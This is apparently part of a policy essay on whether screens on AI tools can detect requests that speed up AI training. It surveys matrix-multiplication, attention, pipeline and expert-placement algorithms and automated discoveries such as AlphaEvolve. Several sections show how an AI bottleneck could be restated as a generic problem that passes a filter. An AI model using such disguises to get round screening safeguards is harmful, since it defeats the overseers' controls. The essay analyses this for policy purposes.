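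Matrix multiplication is a much larger puzzle. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, or about 69 billion when n is 4,096. A program that fetches both numbers from slow memory for every multiplication moves 2n³ words, or about 137 billion. But each entry in the two matrices is used in 4,096 multiplications, so a better program does as many of them as it can while the entry is in fast memory.

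The standard way to do this is to cut all three matrices into square tiles, b numbers on a side. One tile each of A, B and C must fit into a fast memory of M words at the same time, so

3b² ≤ M

Suppose M is 49,152 words, which is 192 kilobytes at four bytes a word. Then b² can be at most 16,384, so b is 128. The program keeps one tile of C in place and brings in the 32 pairs of tiles from A and B that contribute to it, one pair at a time. It now uses each number it fetches in 128 multiplications instead of one, so the traffic falls to 2n³/128. The total, including the 17 million words of the finished matrix C, is about 1.1 billion words. At 1.5 terabytes a second, moving the data takes about 3 milliseconds instead of 0.37 seconds.

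This derivation doesn't depend on anything specific to AI. Marchal's lecture notes, *Introduction to data movement and pebble-game models* (2020), give the same tile size for a computer with a small memory and a disk.

Hong and Kung also proved that the traffic for ordinary matrix multiplication is at least proportional to n³/√S, so four times as much fast memory can at best halve it. Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017), in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*, found the exact leading term, 2n³/√M, which is 0.62 billion words in this example. Their proof represents each multiplication as a small cube whose shadows on three walls mark the entries of A, B and C that it involves. A solid made of such cubes can't contain more cubes than the square root of the product of its three shadows' areas.

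We can divide the program's run into stretches of 2M reads each. During one stretch the program can use at most 3M numbers, the M already in fast memory and the 2M it reads. It can do the most multiplications with M numbers from each matrix, which allows at most √(M × M × M) = M^(3/2). The whole product therefore needs about n³/M^(3/2) stretches, or 2n³/√M reads.

The proof also suggests a better program. Since square tiles from all three matrices leave only a third of the fast memory for C, Smith and colleagues give nearly all of it to C, with a tile about 220 numbers on a side, and bring in A and B as thin strips. This nearly reaches the limit, so for large matrices a solution to the abstract game is most of the design for a fast kernel. (A real one also has to suit the details of a particular chip.)

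Computational chemists have the same puzzle. In *Red-Blue Pebbling Revisited*, Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues (2019) extended the game to many processors that exchange data, and used it to design COSMA, a program that ran 2.2 times as fast as its established competitors on average. One of their tests came from a calculation of the energy of 128 water molecules, which multiplies a 17,408 × 3,735,552 matrix by one of the opposite shape. They note that such lopsided matrices are common in both machine learning and computational chemistry, so a filter couldn't use matrix shape to tell the two fields apart.

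### Attention and the weather stations

Attention is the operation a language model uses to combine information from different tokens. The model computes three vectors for each token: a query, a key and a value. The output for a query q is an average of the values v_j, with weights that depend on the keys k_j:

output = Σ w_j v_j / Σ w_j, where w_j = exp(q·k_j / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each key, and q·k_j multiplies matching entries of q and k_j and adds up the results. The weight is large when the two vectors point in similar directions.

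Statisticians have used a very similar formula since 1964, when Nadaraya and Watson each proposed it. Suppose someone has measured a quantity v_j at several places k_j and wants to estimate it at a new place q. Their method averages the measurements and gives more weight to the nearer ones. With the popular Gaussian weighting function, the weights are

exp(−‖q − k_j‖² / 2h²)

where ‖q − k_j‖ is the distance and h controls how quickly the weight falls off. The squared distance equals ‖q‖² + ‖k_j‖² − 2q·k_j, so the weight is a product of three factors:

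exp(−‖q‖²/2h²) × exp(−‖k_j‖²/2h²) × exp(q·k_j/h²)

The first factor is the same for every measurement, and so is the second if all the keys have the same length. Both then appear in every term of the average's numerator and denominator, so they cancel. This leaves only exp(q·k_j/h²), which gives attention when h² = √d. *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (2022) derives this identity for keys of equal length. In *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026), Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues show that several other weighting functions from statistics correspond to variants of attention that give distant tokens no weight.

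Keys in ordinary language models differ in length, so the second factor no longer cancels. The statistician can still reproduce attention exactly by giving each measurement an additional fixed weight of exp(‖k_j‖²/2h²). Statisticians routinely use fixed weights, for example when one survey answer represents more households than another.

A meteorologist could submit this problem to estimate yesterday's rainfall at thousands of places between weather stations. The keys would be the stations' positions, measured from the centre of the Earth, and the values would be the rainfall recorded at each station. If we treat the Earth as a sphere, all the keys have the same length, so estimating the rainfall with Gaussian weights on straight-line distance is exactly the attention calculation.

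*Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that attention learns its measure of similarity from data, while Nadaraya–Watson regression uses plain geometric distance. This difference matters a great deal to someone designing a model, but much less to someone writing the accelerator kernel, because the kernel receives queries, keys and values that have already been computed.

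### Computing the average in one pass

The direct way to compute attention is to write out a table with a score for every pair of query and key. For a text of 32,768 tokens, the table has more than a billion entries, and moving them in and out of slow memory can take longer than the arithmetic.

A program could avoid the table by adding up the weighted values as it goes, but the exponentials may exceed about e^88, the limit for ordinary 32-bit numbers. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest score from all of them before taking exponentials. This multiplies every weight by the same amount, so the average doesn't change. But the program can't find the largest score until it has gone through every key.

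The solution is to use the largest score so far and correct the totals whenever a larger one appears. The program keeps three things: the running maximum m, the sum of the weights ℓ, and the weighted sum of the values o. For each new score z with value v, it computes

m′ = max(m, z)

ℓ′ = e^(m−m′) ℓ + e^(z−m′)

o′ = e^(m−m′) o + e^(z−m′) v

and at the end the answer is o/ℓ. The table follows three scores, with single numbers as values.

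| New score | New value | m | ℓ | o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 3 | 1.135 | 21.35 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 1.503 | 32.39 |

When the score of 3 arrives, the program multiplies the old totals by e^(−2), or 0.135, before adding the new terms. The final average is 32.39/1.503 = 21.55, which matches the direct formula.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies this idea to whole tiles of keys. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) gives the tiled form. Fast memory holds roughly M/d queries, so for n tokens the program makes about nd/M passes over the keys and values. Each pass reads about nd numbers, for a total of about n²d²/M, compared with at least n² for writing out the table. With 64 entries per key and the same 49,152 words of fast memory, d²/M is one twelfth, though the actual saving also depends on constants that this estimate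 omits.

The underlying question here can again be posed as a pebble game. In *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?* (2024), Saha and Ye used the game to analyse how much memory traffic attention requires. Under certain assumptions, their lower bounds match FlashAttention's traffic up to a constant factor.

Accepting an approximate answer can, in theory, reduce memory traffic. *Approaching I/O-optimality for Approximate Attention* (Papp, Sobczyk and Zouzias, 2026) studies a method that replaces the exponential with a polynomial. Each term of the polynomial splits into a part that depends on the query and a part that depends on the key, so the program can combine the keys and values once and reuse the result for every query. The traffic then grows almost in proportion to n instead of n². The guarantee requires small entries and short vectors, so it may not cover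 the models in use.

Subtracting any constant leaves the average unchanged, so the maximum is only one safe option. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) subtracts a fixed amount where possible, which avoids the corrections. With this and several other changes, its kernel's forward pass was 13% faster than FlashAttention-4's when every token could use all the others, but 1.5% slower when each could use only earlier ones.

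Such a kernel is also useful for optimal transport, the problem of finding the most efficient way to move material from one set of points to another. Sinkhorn's method, a standard way of solving an approximate version, repeatedly adds up exponentials of scores along each row of a table. Ye and colleagues noticed that these sums have the same form as the denominator in attention. They adapted FlashAttention's method, and their program ran up to 32 times as fast as earlier ones that also avoided storing the table. They also proved that the average destination of the material from each point is the output of an attention calculation. Someone could therefore get most of an attention kernel by asking for a faster transport program.

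### A training pipeline as a repair shop

Some models are too large for one machine, so engineers give each of p machines a consecutive group of layers. They cut each batch of training text into m smaller pieces, or microbatches, which pass through the machines in order, like cars on an assembly line.

Suppose each microbatch spends one unit of time at each machine. The last machine has nothing to do for the first p − 1 units, and then works for m units, so the batch takes m + p − 1 units altogether. Every other machine also works for m units and is idle for p − 1, at the beginning, at the end or both. The idle share is

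(p − 1)/(m + p − 1)

With 8 machines and 32 microbatches, the machines are idle for 7/39 of the time, or about 18%. More microbatches would reduce the idle time, but splitting a batch too finely makes each microbatch too small to use a chip well.

Training also has a backward pass, which runs from the last machine to the first. For one microbatch on one machine, let F be the time for the forward pass, B the time to pass the error back, and W the time to calculate the weight changes. In the usual schedule, where machines alternate between forward and backward work, each machine is idle for (p − 1)(F + B + W), and the idle share is still 18%.

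Older software did both parts of the backward work as one step, so the previous machine had to wait for both. But it needs only the first. Nobody needs the changes to the weights until the end of the batch. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, separated the two and postponed the work on the weights. This helps in two ways: the error reaches each machine sooner, because it no longer waits for W at every stop, and the machines fill some of their remaining idle time with the work they postponed. Each effect saves (p − 1)W, which leaves

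(p − 1)(F + B − W)

If the three durations are equal, the idle time falls by two thirds, which cuts the idle share for 8 machines and 32 microbatches from 18% to about 7%. Another schedule removes the idle time entirely by starting more microbatches before the first error comes back. It needs almost twice as much memory for intermediate results, and at least 2p − 1 microbatches for p machines (15 for 8), according to *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). The machines also can't pause after every batch to check for numerical errors, so Qi and colleagues let them carry on and undo the last update in the rare cases where the check fails.

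They tested these ideas on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using 8 graphics processors and 32 microbatches. The usual schedule processed 12.5 training samples per second on each processor. A schedule that used about the same memory processed 13.4, a gain of 7%, and one that used about twice the memory processed 14.8, a gain of 18%. The simple formulas predict gains of 14% and 22%, presumably because they ignore differences between the three durations and the time needed to send data between machines. The model's error after each step was the same to the last bit under all the schedules.

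This makes the schedule easy to separate from the model. Qi and colleagues also wrote the problem as an integer linear program, a standard form that general-purpose solvers accept. Its only inputs are the numbers of machines and microbatches, a memory limit and a few durations. *Efficient Pipeline Planning for Expedited Distributed DNN Training* (2022) treats microbatches as identical jobs and describes the task as a special case of job-shop scheduling, in which jobs visit machines in a set order and all must finish as early as possible. *Automatic Operator-level Parallelism Planning for Distributed Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same comparison for neural networks more generally. Job-shop scheduling is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

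The manager of a workshop that overhauls aircraft engines could ask for the same timetable. Each engine passes through p stations that take it apart, then returns through them in reverse order for reassembly. Each station also has paperwork for every engine, which can wait until the end of the week. Dismantling takes time F, reassembly takes B, and the paperwork takes W. A station has room for the parts of only a few engines at once, so floor space is the limit instead of memory.

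The durations in a scheduling puzzle might reveal that it comes from AI training. Qi and colleagues count the arithmetic operations in a language model's layers and find that B + W = 2F, where F is the forward pass, B computes gradients for a layer's inputs, and W computes gradients for its weights. By the same count, the ratio of F to B to W in the model they tested is about 1 : 1.07 : 0.93. Task times in a real workshop would match this only by coincidence, so a filter with enough knowledge of AI might flag the puzzle. However, the relation is only approximate for measured times, and it is no help if the puzzle sets all three durations to 1, as researchers often do when they design schedules by hand.

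### Dividing experts into equal loads

Many large language models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many separate sub-networks, called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. Developers spread the experts over multiple machines. Some experts receive many more tokens than others, so the machines with less-used experts sit idle until the busiest machine finishes.

If past traffic predicts future traffic well, each expert has a known load, and the task is to divide a list of numbers into groups so that the largest sum is as small as possible. *Towards MoE Deployment* (2023) identifies this as multi-way number partitioning, another NP-hard problem, and adds that each machine should have the same number of experts, to balance memory and simplify communication.

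A common shortcut takes the experts from the heaviest load to the lightest and gives each to the least busy machine with room. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) describes this shortcut as the starting point for an automated search. Suppose the loads are 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and there are two machines with room for three experts each. The shortcut puts 9 on one machine and 8 on the other, then 7 with the 8 and 6 with the 9, so both machines have 15. The 5 then goes to either machine, which makes 20, and the 1 goes to the other, which makes 16. A better method would put 9, 8 and 1 on one machine and 7, 6 and 5 on the other, for 18 each, and finish the layer in 10% less time.

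At the start of every shift, the head nurse on a hospital ward wants to give each nurse the same number of patients and about the same total amount of work. Assigning an AI model's experts to machines is the same kind of problem, and an engineer wouldn't need to disguise it to make it look generic. In *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), the original code for the shortcut already calls the experts "items" and the machines "packs".

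Sometimes no way of dividing the experts among machines balances the load. *CRAFT* (2026) reports a layer in which two experts received about 20% of the traffic, so at least one of them received 10% or more. With more than ten machines, an equal share is below 10%, so the machine holding that expert will be overloaded. Developers therefore put copies of popular experts on several machines and split each expert's traffic among its copies.

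*Fine-grained MoE Load Balancing with Linear Programming* (2025) turns load balancing into a graph problem. It draws each machine as a point, and each expert with two copies as a line between the two machines that hold them. Those two machines can split the expert's load, but no other machine can take any of it. If two experts with loads of 6 and 4 both have their copies on machines 1 and 2, those machines must handle 10 between them, so at least one will have a load of 5 or more, however idle the rest are. In general, the busiest machine's load depends on the group of machines with the most load per machine that can't be moved outside the group. The best placement of experts makes this maximum as low as possible. A city planning its ambulance service could draw the same graph, with stations as points and a line for each district that two stations cover.

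Real placements also have to limit communication, since a token that needs experts on several machines has to be sent to all of them. *Communication-Aware Placement and Pruning for Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Inference* (2026) first puts experts that often work together on the same machine, then swaps experts between busy and quiet machines to even out the load. Several of the resulting placements needed less communication and balanced the load better than the usual practice of assigning experts in numerical order. Partitioning a list of numbers leaves out this trade-off, but a fuller version of the puzzle could include it by adding a penalty for separating certain pairs. The head nurse might well want that version too, so that patients in neighbouring rooms have the same nurse.

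## Have systems found AI-relevant results from problems that never mentioned AI?

Since 2022, several automated searches have found results that could make AI cheaper to train or run, and some started from inputs with no AI vocabulary. These searches are the best evidence for premise 2 of the case against problem-level screens, which is that a bottleneck in AI can be stated without AI vocabulary. They are much weaker evidence that a screen would fail, because the researchers were open about their aims and had no reason to disguise anything, and nobody was testing a screen.

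### AlphaTensor's game

*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) turned the search for tensor decompositions into a single-player game. The board starts as the matrix multiplication tensor. On each move, the player chooses three lists of numbers u, v and w, typically whole numbers from −2 to 2, and subtracts u ⊗ v ⊗ w from the board. The game ends when every entry is 0. Each move corresponds to one multiplication and loses the player one point, so the algorithm with the fewest multiplications gets the best possible score. A player who runs out of moves receives a further penalty, which depends on what is left on the board.

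For 2×2 matrices, the board starts with eight 1s. The standard method removes one of them on each move and scores −8. Strassen's seven products score −7, but playing any of them first leaves the board with more non-zero entries than it started with. The product (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂), for example, removes two of the 1s and turns six 0s into −1s. A player therefore has to look several moves ahead.

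AlphaTensor, the Google DeepMind system that played this game, used a neural network to suggest moves and a tree search to look ahead. The network's input was the board, the last few moves and the move number. The network learned from the system's own games and from 5 million random boards with known solutions. To add variety to the search, Fawzi and colleagues had the system play in about 100,000 randomly chosen bases. This works because a solution in any basis can be converted back into an ordinary algorithm, and it meant most of the boards lacked the familiar pattern of 0s and 1s.

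The best-known result was a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications instead of 49. It works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so it is no use for ordinary neural networks. Another method, for multiplying a 4×5 matrix by a 5×5 matrix, does work with ordinary numbers and takes 76 multiplications instead of the previous best of 80.

In another version of the game, the final score also depended on how long the finished algorithm took to run on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor or a Google TPU, an accelerator designed for AI. The system received no other information about the hardware. For matrices with 8,192 rows and columns, it found algorithms that ran faster than two rounds of Strassen's method on both devices. The new algorithms used more additions, but the compiler could combine these efficiently. An algorithm tuned for one device did less well on the other, so the system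 had learned about each chip from the running times. Fawzi and colleagues timed single matrix products, not model training.

### RXTX

*XXᵀ Can Be Faster* (2025) introduced RXTX, an algorithm for multiplying a matrix by its own transpose. The search was given the formulas for the entries of XXᵀ when X is a 4×4 matrix of blocks. A reinforcement-learning agent, which improves by trial and error, proposed candidate products. One integer program (an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns) then searched for combinations of these products that gave the required entries, and another selected the smallest set of products that could produce all of them.

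The result uses 34 products, compared with 38 for the earlier recursive method. Eight of the 34 again multiply a matrix by its own transpose, and the other 26 are general products. The equation for s, the cost of this special product relative to a general one, becomes

s = (8/49)s + 26/49

so s = 26/41, or about 0.634. The earlier method gives 2/3, which makes RXTX about 5% cheaper.

RXTX ran 9% faster on one ordinary processor than the corresponding routine in BLAS, a standard library for matrix calculations. *XXᵀ Can Be Faster* mentions deep learning among the possible uses but reports no deployment. Muon would be an obvious place to try RXTX, though the extra additions could reduce the gain on an accelerator.

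*Faster Algorithms for Structured Matrix Multiplication via Flip Graph Search* (2025) continued the search with a different method, which moves through a graph whose points are correct multiplication schemes. It also explains why a method for XXᵀ can have a lower constant factor than general matrix multiplication but not a better exponent. If X consists of a matrix A stacked on top of the transpose of a matrix B, then one block of XXᵀ is the general product AB, so any method for XXᵀ can also be used to multiply general matrices.

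### AlphaEvolve and the 48 multiplications

AlphaTensor could only play its one game, but *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves many kinds of programs. Like AgenticEvolve, the system uses language models, in this case Google's Gemini, to edit a starting program, and keeps the versions that score well.

For matrix multiplication, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve a description of the problem and a simple program that searches for tensor decompositions. The evaluator ran each new version on several matrix sizes, with different random starting points. It recorded the smallest number of multiplications the program reached for each size, and how often it got there. After 15 rounds of changes, the program found a way to multiply 4×4 complex matrices using 48 multiplications. Nobody had improved on Strassen's 49 in this setting for 56 years.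 AlphaEvolve also beat the best known results for 13 other matrix sizes.

The 48-multiplication scheme doesn't directly help neural networks. Their weights are normally real numbers, and one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

The problem was pure mathematics, but the starting program contained plenty of AI vocabulary. It adjusted its guesses by gradient descent, with a loss function and Adam, a method used to train neural networks. A keyword list that blocked "gradient descent" could have stopped this search because of its tools but let through AlphaTensor's number arrays, even though AlphaTensor was searching for the same kind of algorithm.

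### Packing jobs with two sizes

Google's data centres use a program called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory can't accept more jobs, so any processors it still has free are stranded. Novikov and colleagues posed this as a packing problem in which each item has two sizes, one for processors and one for memory, and each bin has a limit on both.

AlphaEvolve's task was to improve the rule that ranks the available machines for each new job. Let c be the job's processor requirement divided by the machine's free processors, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The rule it found is

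score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. The sum m/c + c/m is smallest when c and m are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use the same share of both resources. The c + m part favours machines with more free space.

For example, a job might need 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 8 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 10 processors and 5 gigabytes free, so c is 0.2, m is 0.8 and the score is −5.25. The job goes to the first machine because its score is higher, leaving 2 processors and 4 gigabytes free there. The second machine would have been left with 8 processors but only 1 gigabyte of memory.

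The search started from the rule Google was already using. A simulator scored each candidate rule on past records of jobs and machines, and the researchers checked the best one on more recent data. Google deployed the new rule across all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The new rule had been in use for more than a year when Google DeepMind announced the system in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

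The published code refers only to processors and memory, apart from the function's name. But the white paper doesn't include the prompt, so the full input may have contained more information. The link to AI is also indirect, because Google's data centres run many other services and Novikov and colleagues don't say how much of the recovered capacity went to AI.

### Placing experts with OpenEvolve

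Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tried a similar approach with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. One of their tasks in *Barbarians at the Gate* was to spread the experts of a mixture-of-experts model over several graphics processors. The task description was openly about AI, but the code used generic terms such as "items" and "packs".

The evaluator was a 168-line simulator that replayed changes in demand for each expert. It gave equal weight to how evenly a program spread the work and how quickly it found a new arrangement. The starting program, published by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, took about 540 milliseconds because it placed the experts one by one. An unpublished program from a leading AI lab took 19.6 milliseconds. OpenEvolve's best program took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. The search lasted about five hours and cost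 less than $10.

Most of the improvement came from assigning the experts to packs one at a time, heaviest first, and reversing the order of the packs after each round. The experts are numbered from 0 in that order, and the P packs from 0 to P − 1. Dividing i by P gives a whole-number quotient r and a remainder q. Expert i goes to pack q if r is even, and to pack P − 1 − q if r is odd.

With loads of 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 1 and two packs, one pack gets 9, 6 and 5, and the other gets 8, 7 and 1. The totals are 20 and 16, the same as with DeepSeek's method, while the ideal is 18 each. But each expert's place now depends only on its position in the list, so a graphics processor can work out all the places at once. The lab's unpublished program already used this trick, and OpenEvolve found it independently.

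The follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In*, reports a program that takes 1.51 milliseconds, about 13 times as fast as the lab's. That result was not typical. The researchers tested three search systems with two language models each and ran every combination three times. Average scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.134, and only one combination beat the best human solution, which scored 0.127.

One of the systems decides how many copies to make of each expert using a method from political science, which Alexander Hamilton proposed for dividing seats in the US House of Representatives among the states. Suppose three experts receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the traffic, and there is room for seven copies. Their exact shares are 3.5, 2.1 and 1.4. Hamilton's method first gives them 3, 2 and 1 copies, then gives the remaining copy to the expert with the largest fraction left over, which makes 4, 2 and 1. An engineer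 could have asked for a fast way to apportion seats in a parliament and used the answer to allocate copies of experts.

The Berkeley group had less success compressing a model's weights, where the task was to choose how many bits to use for each column. After 12 hours, the new method used about as many bits as the existing one, but the model's perplexity was 14.2% worse. Measuring perplexity means running a language model, which makes each test slow and would make the evaluator hard to pass off as generic code.

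### A kernel for training Gemini

The clearest benefit for AI came from a task that was explicitly about AI. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, and an important kernel in that training multiplies matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the chip's memory, the compiler and the operations that run alongside the kernel. Engineers had been hand-writing rules for choosing the tile size, which could take months.

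Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve improve these rules. They collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, and the evaluator timed each candidate on real TPUs. They used half of the shapes to guide the search and the other half to test the result. AlphaEvolve changed only the choice of tiles, so it could not introduce mistakes into the multiplication. After a few days, it had a rule that made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%. If a 23% speed-up means that the kernel finishes in 1/1.23 of the time, it saves about 19%, so this kernel must have accounted for about 5% of the training time.

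AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by 32%, working on compiler-generated code, and removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU. Other design software found the circuit improvement independently.

The table lists the main cases roughly in order of how much AI content their inputs contained.

| System and task | Input as posed | Visible AI content | Use of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
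| AlphaTensor, matrix products | Array of numbers | None | Speed tests on a GPU and a TPU |
| RXTX, matrix times its transpose | Formulas for the entries of XXᵀ | None | Speed test on an ordinary processor |
| AlphaEvolve, packing jobs | Rule based on processors and memory | None in the published code beyond the system's name; prompt unpublished | All Google data centres |
| AlphaEvolve, 4×4 matrices | Mathematical problem and search program | Training methods in the code | Mathematical record |
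| OpenEvolve, placing experts | Task description and code for items and packs | Open in the description | Tests in a simulator |
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini kernel | Rule for tile sizes, timed on TPUs | Open | Training Gemini |

The purely mathematical inputs produced results with no reported use in AI. The only measured saving in AI training, 1% for Gemini, came from the kernel task, which was the most openly AI-related. This weakens the evidence for premise 2. The difference is probably because Google chose the kernel as a known bottleneck, whereas the mathematical searches were mainly meant to beat records.

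The kernel task may not have needed its AI vocabulary. Its solution is a function that takes the dimensions of two matrices and returns a tile size, and its score is a running time. AlphaTensor had already adapted to particular chips using running times alone. But Novikov and colleagues didn't try the kernel task without its AI details, so we don't know how much they helped.

### What users submit in 2026

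Google now uses AlphaEvolve regularly to design TPUs. According to Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), one of the system's circuit designs has gone into the next generation of the chips. The payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest transformer models (the type of network behind most language models).

Some of AlphaEvolve's other successes look much more generic. It took two days to find better rules for what to discard from a full cache, a small store of frequently used data. This had previously taken people months. FM Logistic, a delivery company, used AlphaEvolve to make its routes 10.4% more efficient.

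Google also sells access to AlphaEvolve. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes the main input as working code and measures of how well it performs. Sample requests in Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* include finding a better algorithm for a "scheduling function" and improving a "loss function". A loss function suggests machine learning, but a scheduling function could be for almost anything, so a screen would have to infer its purpose from the code.

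Users often provide more than code. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, says the input includes a description of the problem in ordinary language. This description guides the language model towards what the user wants, and could also help a filter recognise AI problems. The experts in the study spent months refining their goals as early results revealed constraints they had missed.

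Leaving out background information can make the search less effective. AlphaEvolve did worse at finding tensor decompositions when Novikov and colleagues removed the problem-specific context from its prompts. But the context for a tensor problem can be entirely mathematical, so this result doesn't show how much worse the search would do if a user left out only the references to AI.

People can also run similar systems themselves. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as open-source alternatives. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine test problems. Someone who runs one of these systems with a downloadable language model doesn't have to submit the problem to a company that might screen it.

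AI vocabulary can also appear in a problem that has nothing to do with AI. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), researchers gave AlphaEvolve instructions, starting code and an evaluator for making encryption run faster on Google's AI chips (TPUs). A filter that blocked every request to speed up TPU code would have blocked this work.

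## Is usefulness for AI a property of the problem at all?

Screening can mean recognising that a submitted problem is mathematically the same as a known AI computation, or predicting whether someone will use the answer to build AI. A screen can succeed at the first and fail at the second. For example, it might correctly find the arithmetic of attention in a request for a faster optimal-transport program, but that wouldn't show whether the sender moves freight or trains language models.

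Recognition has a right answer that depends only on the mathematics, even if finding it might take an impractical amount of computation. A problem's end use depends on what people do with its solution, and the text of the problem may contain no information about that.

### The same text from two people

Suppose a weather service and an AI company both want to multiply matrices faster, and both submit exactly this:

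> Let T = Σ e_ij ⊗ e_jk ⊗ e_ki, with i, j and k running from 1 to 5. Write T as a sum of as few terms u ⊗ v ⊗ w as possible.

A problem-level screen's verdict depends only on the text it is given. Here the weather service's text and the AI company's are identical, so both get the same verdict. If the screen should allow the weather service and stop the AI company, it will be wrong about one of them. Adding randomness doesn't help, because the screen would then block each with the same probability.

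This doesn't depend on how good the filter is. A better filter misses fewer disguised problems, but even a model that knew all of mathematics and its applications would have only the text to judge by. Suppose 100 people submit the problem above and 30 of them work on AI. A filter that allows it makes 30 mistakes, one that blocks it makes 70, and no filter can average fewer than 30.

In practice, the two texts might differ. Weather modellers might ask about other matrix sizes or leave in the names of physical quantities, and a screen could treat such habits as evidence. The AI company can copy those habits only if the answer to the copied problem still suits its needs. For example, a schedule for a particular training run is useful only if the submitted durations are close to the real ones. The argument is therefore strongest for general-purpose problems, where everybody can use the same answer.

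A screen could treat the two senders differently if it were also given their identities or their promises about how they would use the answer, as some rules on sensitive technology require, but it would then no longer be screening the problem alone. Even then, the weather service might publish its new routine, and the AI company could download it.

### Uses that arrive later

Sometimes nobody knows the end use when the problem is posed. Volker Strassen published his method for multiplying matrices in 1969, decades before anyone trained large neural networks. He had started out hoping to show that faster multiplication was impossible, so asking him his purpose would not have revealed a use in AI.

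Yegor Zolotarev's work on approximation, from 1877, became relevant to AI after an even longer delay. The sign function is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones. Zolotarev looked for the best approximation to it among odd rational functions, which divide one polynomial by another. Amsel and colleagues describe the explicit formula he found for numbers between ℓ and 1 when the numerator has degree 2q + 1 and the denominator degree 2q. Muon, from 2024, also approximates the sign function, but with polynomials alone. Dividing by a polynomial in a matrix would mean inverting a matrix or using another slow procedure, and speed matters much more than accuracy in Muon. So AI developers took up Zolotarev's problem without using his formula directly.

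In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that centring equal spheres on the points of the E8 lattice packs them as densely as possible in eight dimensions. In 2024 QuIP# used E8 to compress language models, and its designers mentioned the optimal packing as an attraction of the lattice. But density differs from rounding error, and their code would have worked just as well without Viazovska's proof.

None of these three mathematicians could have declared the AI use in advance. But the cases are hand-picked, and most theorems are never used in AI. A government that wanted to slow AI down for five years could also ignore applications that take a century to appear. That argument is reasonable for Zolotarev but weaker for E8, where the gap was eight years. AI systems that search new mathematics for applications might shorten the gap further.

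### Blocking above a threshold

Someone who accepts all of this can still defend using a screen. A screen can estimate how likely a given text is to be used for AI and how much that use would matter, then block the text if the expected harm is too high. This doesn't require predicting what a particular person will do.

Let p be the probability that a request is for AI, h the harm from helping with AI, and c the cost of blocking a harmless request. The screen should block when

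p × h > (1 − p) × c

To see how this works, take two routines. One multiplies two general matrices. The other computes attention in its usual form, which *H2O* (2023), a paper on running language models more efficiently, writes as

D⁻¹ exp(QKᵀ) V

where Q, K and V are n × d matrices holding the queries, keys and values. The exponential applies to each entry separately, and D contains the row sums that turn the results into averages. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a faster matrix routine and 100 of them work on AI, while 100 people ask for a faster attention routine and 90 of them do. These numbers are invented, as are the costs: 1 for blocking a harmless request and 4 for helping with AI.

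| Routine | Requests | For AI | Loss if allowed | Loss if blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix product | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| Attention | 100 | 90 | 360 | 10 |

The screen should allow the matrix routine and block the attention routine. Its total loss is then 410, compared with 760 for allowing everything and 910 for blocking everything. It still makes 110 mistakes and provides no information about any individual, but it does better than having no screen.

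The example assumes that helping with AI does equal harm in both cases. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training, so a large improvement there could matter much more than a faster attention routine. If we raise the harm for the matrix routine from 4 to 20, allowing it does 2,000 units of harm and blocking it still does 900. The screen should then block a request that has only a 10% chance of being for AI, and 900 people with harmless purposes would not get the routine.

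They wouldn't be the only ones affected. Multiplication is closely tied to other operations in linear algebra, such as inverting a matrix. Take any two n × n matrices A and B and place them in a larger matrix made of nine blocks, where I is the identity matrix. Its inverse contains their product in the top right corner:

```
I  A  0                  I  −A  AB
0  I  B    inverts to    0   I  −B
0  0  I                  0   0   I
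```

A method for inverting matrices with a better exponent would therefore give multiplication the same exponent. A small saving in inversion wouldn't carry over to multiplication, because the large matrix has three times as many rows. But inversion and multiplication are also linked in everyday software, because standard programs for solving large systems of linear equations do most of their computation in a matrix-product routine. A screen that blocked work on faster matrix products would also have to block much of the work on faster equation solvers, which structural engineers, statisticians and weather forecasters depend on.

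If the designers exempted general linear algebra, they would protect the forecasters, but they would also let through the decomposition of small tensors, the product of a matrix with its own transpose, and the central calculation in Muon. The exemption would cover almost everything about neural-network arithmetic that can be stated as pure mathematics.

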